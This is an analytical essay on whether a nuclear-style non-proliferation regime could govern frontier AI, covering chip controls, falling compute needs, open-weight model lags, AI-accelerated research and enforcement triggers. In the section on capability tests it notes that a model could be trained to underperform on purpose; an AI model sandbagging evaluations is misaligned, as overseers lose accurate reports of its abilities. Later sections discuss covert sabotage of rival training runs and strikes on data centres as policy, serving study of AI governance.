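Both effects are probably real, but they work on different timescales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable advanced memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei would still remain far behind overall because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

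Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose of the control. The chokepoint may keep China behind the United States into the 2030s, but it will fail much sooner if the aim is to prevent anyone from reaching some fixed and dangerous amount of computing power. By 2030 China could have 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents from Huawei alone, which is between half and four-fifths of everything Nvidia will make in 2026. An agreement to limit AI would need to achieve the second aim, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when a rival has a better one.

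Nuclear suppliers kept their leverage by selling reactors and fuel under inspection while refusing to sell the plants that make bomb material. The chip equivalent would be to sell China a limited number of chips each year, for use in data centres open to inspectors, while continuing to withhold chipmaking equipment. The drawbacks are that China would gain computing power and that the inspections would need some of the hardware checks still in development. But Chinese developers would have less reason to switch to Huawei, and the United States could stop the sales if China broke the terms. The offer would be most valuable to China over the next two years, after its supply of foreign memory runs out and before Chinese factories can replace it.

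## How do AI's diffuse inputs change the answer?

Chips are the only input to frontier AI that comes from a handful of suppliers. Developers also need algorithms, skilled people and data, which spread easily, and the trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. An agreement is therefore unlikely to keep a given AI capability scarce for long. Limiting the most advanced training is more practical, because only a few developers can currently buy enough compute for it.

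### Inputs without a chokepoint

Better algorithms for training and running models let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a bomb design, which governments tried to keep secret with limited success. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. They could not have built it without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas an AI developer can try a new training method on any suitable chips.

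Companies can keep a method secret for a while, and they evidently think it worthwhile. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the information could speed up other developers. A treaty could require this kind of secrecy, or restrict the research itself, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would, but it could not recall methods that researchers have already published.

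A shortage of skilled people could hold back a nuclear programme. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge parts but lacked the expertise to make them work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills. Those scientists had worked for one government, often in closed cities, whereas AI researchers work for private companies and change jobs freely. The most valuable AI researchers are still a small group, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies. A government could limit what these people disclose, but a democracy would struggle to stop them from moving abroad.

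Measurements from test explosions are a partial nuclear equivalent of AI training data, and a test ban keeps newcomers from collecting them. But much of the text used to train AI is on the public web. Developers also pay for data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). They can also train a new model on an existing model's output, which is called distillation. In an early demonstration, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Governments could probably restrict narrow collections, such as laboratory results on dangerous pathogens, but not the general data that makes a model capable.

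The nuclear comparison is weakest for trained models, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, while a second warhead needs as much plutonium as the first. Developers of closed models can guard the weights by running the model on their own computers and letting customers use it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and after that it cannot withdraw the model, monitor who uses it or keep its safeguards in place, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

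### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a closed model had first reached the same score on a broad index of capability. A closed model had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

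Other measures give similar results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in their organisation's October 2025 analysis. In cyber capabilities, which matter more for security, AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the lag at six to seven months. These figures show no clear trend.

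An open model that trails closed models by a few months can be much less capable. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and its later results for open models did not show whether open models would match those jumps. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open model on cyber when it was released, was well below the best closed American models. Published lags are also measured from the day a closed model went on sale, so they don't account for the better models that companies have not released.

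For a treaty, the nationality of these developers matters as much as the lag. If only the United States prohibited its companies from publishing strong models, the best downloadable model would stay the same, because it is Chinese. If only China did so, the best downloadable model would be Amazon's, which is about three months further behind. Restrictions in both countries would increase the lag much more.

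### Why a fixed limit decays

Negotiators might cap AI training at 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) because they think larger training runs could be dangerous. The cap would gradually lose its effect as algorithms and data improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 23, in three years, so a capability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below the cap.

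More recent estimates suggest that the requirement is falling faster. Ho's best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The table assumes that 8,000 chips could complete the original training run in a year. It shows, for different rates of decline, how many of the same chips could reach the same capability after three years of progress, again in a year-long run.

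| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000 |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 350 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's range) | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Less than 1 |

Inspectors could probably find 8,000 chips in one place and might find 350, but eight chips fit in a single server. By then, the same cap would also allow leaders to build models far more capable than the ones it was meant to prevent.

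There is evidence of this decay. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Less than three years later, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 28% as many. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, 22 points above the original GPT-4's 126. For comparison, the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. A cap on training compute set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would not have stopped a much better model in 2026.

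Ho stresses that the estimates are very rough. Those in the studies he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of the measured gain comes from better data, including data that larger models produced, so a model trained with little compute may also depend on the compute another developer used to train a larger one. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. In one experiment, a modern type of model was 6 times as efficient as an older type in a small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A developer with few chips would gain less than the average from such a method.

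On the other hand, developers may need less compute to catch up with an existing capability than leaders needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that the compute needed to catch up will fall roughly twentyfold over the next year. The method behind the title's figure gives a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged. MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but its estimate is within Ho's range.

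Negotiators could lower the cap each year. By Ho's best guess, they would have to cut it by 90% a year to hold capability constant. Each cut would bring more developers under the agreement, which would soon cover university laboratories and ordinary businesses as well as a few very large data centres.

### Why the frontier can stay concentrated

The same progress also helps the developers with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the logic in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A developer spends *i* dollars, which buys a number of operations *f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*) that depends on the price of chips. Its algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance

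*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given investment also yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect, so all developers improve and the largest spender stays ahead.

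Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations with today's methods, more than anyone can afford. Three developers have constant but very different compute budgets.

| Developer | Largest affordable training run | Years until it can reach the capability, if needs fall 10-fold a year | If needs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 1 | 2.2 |
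| Follower | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3 | 6.6 |
| Small developer | 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 5 | 11.1 |

The leader gets the capability first, and by the time the follower reaches it in year three, the leader can afford a training run a hundred times larger. In practice, leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their best methods secret, which increases their advantage. The advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Many programs can now read handwritten digits almost perfectly, so the largest developer gains almost nothing on that task by spending more.

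In the years before followers catch up, leaders can discover that a capability is dangerous, tell governments, and build defences. In cybersecurity, defenders with a stronger model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers with a weaker model exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. In such a field, a leader's better model offers little protection because the older model is already good enough to do the damage.

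Publishing the weights removes most of this preparation time. In the example, the follower takes two years to catch up with the leader by training its own model. If a developer four months behind the leader publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability four months after the leader.

### Limits on the frontier and limits on a capability

A limitation agreement applies at the frontier, where only a few developers could violate it at any given time. Violating it would require very large data centres, and chip controls would help keep the number of such developers small. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the agreement's cap, but they could start with a small group of developers.

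A compute cap would have a less obvious drawback. If all three developers in the example had to stay within 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the dangerous capability would first appear in year three instead of year one. But the leader and the follower would reach it at the same time, so the world would gain two years without the capability and lose the two years in which only one developer had it. Because the leader would lose its advantage, it would have good reason to insist on restrictions for followers too, and followers would have good reason to suspect its motives.

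A non-proliferation agreement for AI would cover a fixed capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. At first, only the one or two leading developers need to cooperate. A few years later, training a model with that capability is cheap, so every developer that can afford it must cooperate, and eventually there will be too many to supervise. The NPT has lasted more than half a century partly because nuclear material never became cheap in this way. An AI agreement could probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few years, and governments would have to use that time to prepare for it.

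That delay could still be very valuable, because vaccines, better screening of synthetic DNA orders and repairs to vulnerable software all take time. But an agreement that promised to prevent proliferation permanently would probably fail, and its failure could discredit AI agreements with more modest aims.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI is now speeding up its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

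The exact speed is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot judge the evidence that Anthropic withheld. Even so, METR had much better access than other outside researchers, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

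Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both software and compute, so if software alone causes the doubling, it has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute grows as before, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests an increase of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

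Faster models could produce still faster research, and Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that progress might slow even after AI has taken over the research, because there are limits to how well millions of automated researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Even if AI progress only stayed at twice its earlier pace, the 20 months that the NPT took to enter into force would bring more than three years of progress at the earlier pace, so a technical limit could be out of date before it became law.

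It can be hard to tell whether an AI model has crossed even a limit set by its own developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about this months later, inspectors from a rival country would find it even harder to judge.

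Treaty drafters could put the technical limits in an annex and let a standing committee change them. Similarly, members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and no country has to ratify the change. But a country that lost such a vote on AI might have to stop a project worth billions of dollars, so the United States and China would probably each demand a veto. A safer default would be a cap that falls automatically on a fixed schedule unless both countries agree to change it. If they disagreed, the cap would stay in force and keep falling, whereas a fixed cap would in effect loosen over time.

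Automated research could make one of the diffuse inputs easier to control. If AI does most of the work that scarce human experts do now, research will depend more on the chips that run the AI. Limits on compute would then slow algorithmic progress as well as model training. That would help only while chips were not becoming much more productive, and METR's findings suggest they are.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

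In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that these differences make the nuclear framework a mistake. They give three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as completely as plutonium or enriched uranium. AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, while even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

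Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They accept that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated, but expect that to be temporary. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have little need for restricted chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

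Supporters of compute limits have a good reply to the point about generality, because a limit on the largest training runs would leave nearly all uses of AI alone. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models. Backovsky and Bryson add in *Going Nuclear?* that computation is a physical process that takes space and energy, and that the IAEA already deals with nuclear technology in medicine and agriculture as well as in power stations.

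This reply works for limits on frontier AI, but it gets weaker for any fixed capability as the compute needed for that capability falls. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right about most of what an "NPT for AI" would try to do over ten or twenty years, but less convincing about the next few years. They cite chip smuggling as evidence that chips are hard to control, but export controls have left China with far less compute than the United States.

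The gradual value of AI also helps agreements in a way that Horowitz and Kahn do not discuss. If a slightly better model brings only a slightly stronger position, a small violation of a limit is less frightening, and rivals can accept imperfect inspection. They allow that superintelligence could change this by giving whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Rivals who expected that would want near-perfect inspection, but AI's widespread uses make intrusive inspection harder to accept.

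### Treaties bind states, but companies build the models

In the United States, only the president can order the launch of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the president with the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. No president or parliament has to approve the release. The harm would come later, from people who misuse the model.

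Private ownership does not rule out a treaty, since the IAEA already inspects private nuclear sites as well as public ones. In the United States, a 1954 law let private companies into the nuclear industry under federal regulation (The National Interest, 2025), so they entered an industry that the government already controlled. In AI, the companies came first, and governments would have to impose controls on firms that already own the data centres, employ the experts and have hundreds of millions of customers.

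An AI treaty would therefore need domestic laws behind it in each country with a frontier developer. Those laws would have to let governments license large training runs, admit inspectors to company premises and block the publication of dangerous weights. A president's signature would achieve little if Congress refused to pass such a law or a court struck it down. Some of this could start without a treaty. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Open models need advance review more than closed ones do, because a government cannot reverse their release.

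CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) points out that commercial incentives will strongly influence how far AI capabilities spread. This changes which treaty promises require large concessions. The nuclear powers gave up little by promising not to give their weapons to anyone, because by 1968 they mostly had no wish to. The same promise for AI would stop companies from publishing models with specified dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers, who publish many of their strongest models, would give up more than American developers, who sell most of theirs as closed services. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips.

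## What would trigger enforcement, and would anyone act?

Even an AI agreement backed by strong domestic laws would need a plan for responding if a government broke it. An enforcement trigger is a defined event or finding that obliges or authorises others to respond to a suspected violation. The nuclear system has a fairly clear procedure for deciding that a state has broken the rules, but it doesn't require anyone to punish the state, and punishment has usually taken years. Governments would probably have much less time to respond to a violation of an AI agreement.

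### From suspicion to response

The NPT does not specify who should respond to a violation, and the procedure comes mainly from the IAEA's founding statute. Inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a board of 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Those five are also the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states.

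The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself and can only inform those who can (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, by the American nuclear-risk non-profit NTI, lists three things that may make an agreement viable: detecting a significant violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. Inspectors can help with detection, but governments decide whether and how to respond.

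### Iraq and North Korea

In Iraq, sanctions and military force came before inspectors discovered the nuclear violation. The Security Council imposed sanctions in August 1990 because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army early the next year. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors very wide access, which allowed them to uncover the secret enrichment programme that routine inspections had missed. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach in July 1991, its first such finding against any state, and inspectors then dismantled the programme. This was probably the most thorough enforcement in the treaty's history, but it depended on a war that began for another reason.

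North Korea's case followed the proper order but achieved much less. In 1992 inspectors' measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but, with China opposed to sanctions, imposed none. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002.

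In February 2003, a month after North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA board reported the country to the UN Security Council again. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, when it responded within five days to North Korea's first nuclear test, the event the whole system was meant to prevent.

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed two hidden nuclear sites in August 2002. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate, and Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, 52 months after the exposure.

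Some of that delay was deliberate, because governments hoped for a settlement. In 2015, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports showed Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The threat of punishment gives a state less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

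The next round moved much faster. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the inspection never happened. The United States joined the attack later that month. Neither country had Security Council authorisation, and Israel has never joined the NPT.

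The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This war also included strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran is still a party to the treaty and must accept inspections, but it has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, but says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that what inspectors learn must stay confidential.

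Iranian lawmakers also submitted a bill in September to withdraw from the treaty, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

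The 2025 strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants it was known to be operating, but they also left the IAEA knowing much less about the programme. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost track of it for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

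### Who gets punished

Governments follow patterns in choosing which violators to punish. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines how states responded between 1957 and 2001 to others that were seeking or already had nuclear weapons. He measured how far each of those states had committed itself to non-proliferation by its record of joining 22 nuclear agreements.

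The more of these agreements a state had joined, the less likely others were to threaten or impose sanctions on it, or to consider attacking its nuclear sites. Among pairs of countries where punishment was a realistic possibility, governments were about 9 percentage points less likely to sanction, or threaten to sanction, a state with a strong record of joining than one with a weak record, and about 10 points less likely to consider an attack. Kaplow suggests that governments see a violator that has joined many agreements as easier to persuade, and less dangerous if persuasion fails. His later book chapter, *Enforcement* (2022), also reports that such states are less likely to face costly punishment.

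Membership of the NPT itself had the opposite effect. In one version of the model, it roughly quadrupled the odds of sanctions, while joining all of the available agreements rather than none cut the odds by about three-quarters. A state that had joined everything would then face about the same odds as one that had joined nothing. The NPT may therefore help to mobilise governments against a violator even though it does not oblige them to act.

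The study provides little evidence about actual attacks, because its data include only 12 cases, counting each pair of countries once per year. Governments may also have spared some violators because of other factors that are correlated with treaty records, although Kaplow accounted for alliances with nuclear powers and for how similarly countries voted at the UN.

An AI agreement that left punishment to its members would probably produce a similar pattern. A government that attended every summit and signed every declaration might get the benefit of the doubt when inspectors found a suspicious data centre. That patience could be sensible if the violation was a mistake, but it would also give a determined cheat an easy way to gain time.

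### Do penalties make treaties work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of treaty effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They could combine the results of 82. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

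Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design feature linked to better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier defines an enforcement mechanism as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. The nuclear system barely meets that definition. The IAEA's board can suspend technical help, and the agency's member states can vote to suspend a violator's membership rights, but serious penalties depend on a political decision in the Security Council.

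These results apply only partly to arms control. The review excluded treaties between two countries, so it does not cover most of the agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own weapons. Where it found no effect, there may have been too few good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The finding about enforcement combines security treaties with those on subjects such as human rights and pollution. It may also reflect a selection effect, because governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply.

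The review gives some support to starting an AI agreement with very few countries. Treaties with fewer negotiating parties tended to do better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. The researchers also found larger effects soon after signing than after ratification, which suggests that attention and contacts during negotiations may matter more than the legal commitment.

### What could trigger a response in AI

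A good trigger is clear, rarely goes off by mistake and leaves time to respond. The most obvious triggers for an AI agreement each fail at least one of these tests.

| Trigger | Clarity | False alarms | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | High, if the rules say exactly what to count | Few, if inspectors can read chip records | Days for a leader, months for a small developer |
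| Undeclared data centre | High, if states must declare sites before building | Some, because legal sites can look similar from above | A year or more, if inspectors find it early |
| Dangerous result in a capability test | Low, because experts dispute the tests | Many, and tests also miss dangers | Little, because the model already exists |
| Serious incident | The harm is clear, but the cause may not be | Few about the harm, more about who caused it | None for that incident |

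A compute limit leaves the least time for enforcement against the largest developers, which matter most. Suppose each H100-equivalent chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A site the size of Colossus 2, with computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three days. A developer with 1% of that computing power would need almost nine months. Inspectors might catch the smaller developer partway through, but the larger one would finish before a committee could meet. Compute limits also restrict capabilities less as training methods improve.

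An undeclared data centre gives much earlier warning, because construction takes longer than training, but only if the duty to declare it starts early. Under the inspection rules that applied to Iran in 2002, a state did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran could therefore argue that it had broken no rule by building its Natanz enrichment plant in secret. An AI agreement could require developers to declare a data centre when they order the chips or apply for a large power connection.

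Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangers people fear, but they are a poor basis for sanctions. Results depend on how testers question the model, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Even well-informed assessors can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models. A worrying result is a better reason to run more tests and delay release than to impose sanctions.

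Enforcement triggered by an incident would come too late to prevent the first harm, but the incident could justify an investigation and stricter limits. Governments would have to establish whether a state, a company or a criminal with a downloaded model was responsible, which could take longer than the incident itself.

A refused inspection may be the most practical trigger for enforcement. It is usually easy to establish whether inspectors were let in, whereas a suspicious reading on a power meter can have several explanations. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was the clearest warning the IAEA ever got from that country. But a refusal does not prove guilt, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its programmes. The penalty should therefore be one that governments can quickly reverse.

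### Fourteen doublings

The nuclear procedure is slow, even allowing for the time governments deliberately spent negotiating. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, was doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows how many doublings would occur during some of the nuclear delays at that rate.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
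|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from exposure to UN sanctions | 52 | 14.4 | About 22,000-fold |
| North Korea, from the 2003 report to UN sanctions | 44 | 12.2 | About 4,800-fold |
| Iran, from the 2005 finding to UN sanctions | 15 | 4.2 | 18-fold |
| A 30-day deadline | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |

These figures illustrate the pace of progress and are not a forecast. METR's trend rests largely on software tasks, and nobody knows how long it will last. In November, public models could handle tasks that take a person up to about 27 hours, so 14 more doublings would bring that to more than 200 working years. But even the 15 months between the board's finding and sanctions would be enough for a violator's models to become far more capable than the ones that caused the complaint.

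### Penalties that start automatically

A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto UN sanctions, but the 2015 Iran deal included a way around this, known as "snapback". If any participant told the Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

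Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, and UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically 30 days later. Iran had started to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in July 2019, so the decision to start that process took more than six years. By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which weakens them because each government has to apply UN sanctions itself.

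Under an AI agreement, chip deliveries to a member that refused an inspection could stop after a fixed number of days unless the other members voted to continue them. This would be a credible threat to countries that depend on American chips, and to China if it had agreed to limits in exchange for chips. It would not work against the United States, which designs most of the chips, although China could respond to an American refusal by restricting exports of refined rare-earth metals.

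If one of the two leading countries broke its limit, the simplest automatic penalty would be to release the other from its own. No committee would have to act, but a single violation could end the agreement. A milder rule would let the injured country match the violation and no more. If one country trained a model with twice the permitted compute, the other could do the same once, and the limit would then apply to both again.

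### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any state close to dominating others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree on the order of these steps and build data centres far from cities.

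Deterrence by sabotage offers a way to stop the United States or China without anyone's permission, which the other designs struggle to do. Its weakness is that the trigger would be a prediction. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A saboteur would have to act on a prediction of what a rival's project would become, and each government would make that prediction in secret.

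Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, covertly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by early 2010. The sabotage did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich more uranium than before. AI projects may recover even faster, because a developer that keeps copies of a model's weights at several sites can resume training elsewhere, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges. Sabotage might delay a project by months, and a government that expected it would have good reason to hide its work and protect it better, which would make monitoring harder.

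### A treaty that authorises force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement combines explicit limits with a right to use force. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

The low limit on chips compensates for how quickly a large site could exceed the training limit. Under the same assumptions as before, Colossus 2 could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 40 minutes, too quickly for anyone to detect the training while it was happening. Sixteen H100s would need about five years. Inspectors would therefore look mainly for unregistered chips, and a violation would be fairly clear once found. However, the training limit is about a sixth of what Kimi K2.5 needed, so developers would have to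 stop work that is routine today.

The draft agreement would let members take "protective actions" against any state, whether or not it had joined, if there were credible evidence that the state was about to build superintelligence. Where time allowed, members would try sanctions and diplomacy first. The permitted actions go as far as cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. This would give governments clearer authority than Israel and the United States had when they attacked Iran, but it would not make them more willing to attack a nuclear power. The draft also lets a member act on its own judgement of the evidence, which can be badly wrong, as it was before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

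### Does speed make war more likely?

The main objection to fast triggers is that they leave no time to discover a mistake. Suppose forbidden work is hidden at two of 1,000 large data centres, and a monitoring system catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. On average, it would flag about 12 sites, only about two of which would be in violation. Inspecting all 12 would be reasonable, but bombing them would be a catastrophe and could start a nuclear war if some were in the United States or China.

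Advocates of fast triggers can reply that an alarm could automatically lead to a step short of force, such as an inspection, a temporary halt to training or a pause in chip deliveries, which governments could reverse if the alarm was false. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can already demand an inspection of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Yet members went more than 25 years without demanding one, probably because a demand would amount to a public accusation. If an alarm triggered the inspection under a rule agreed in advance, no government would have to make the accusation.

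A slow procedure can also be dangerous, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and sees no way to stop it in time through the agreement, may decide to attack on its own. A quick inspection would give it an alternative. The argument for quick inspections is strongest when both sides would accept the findings. A quick inspection would not help if one side had already decided to strike, as in Iran in June 2025.

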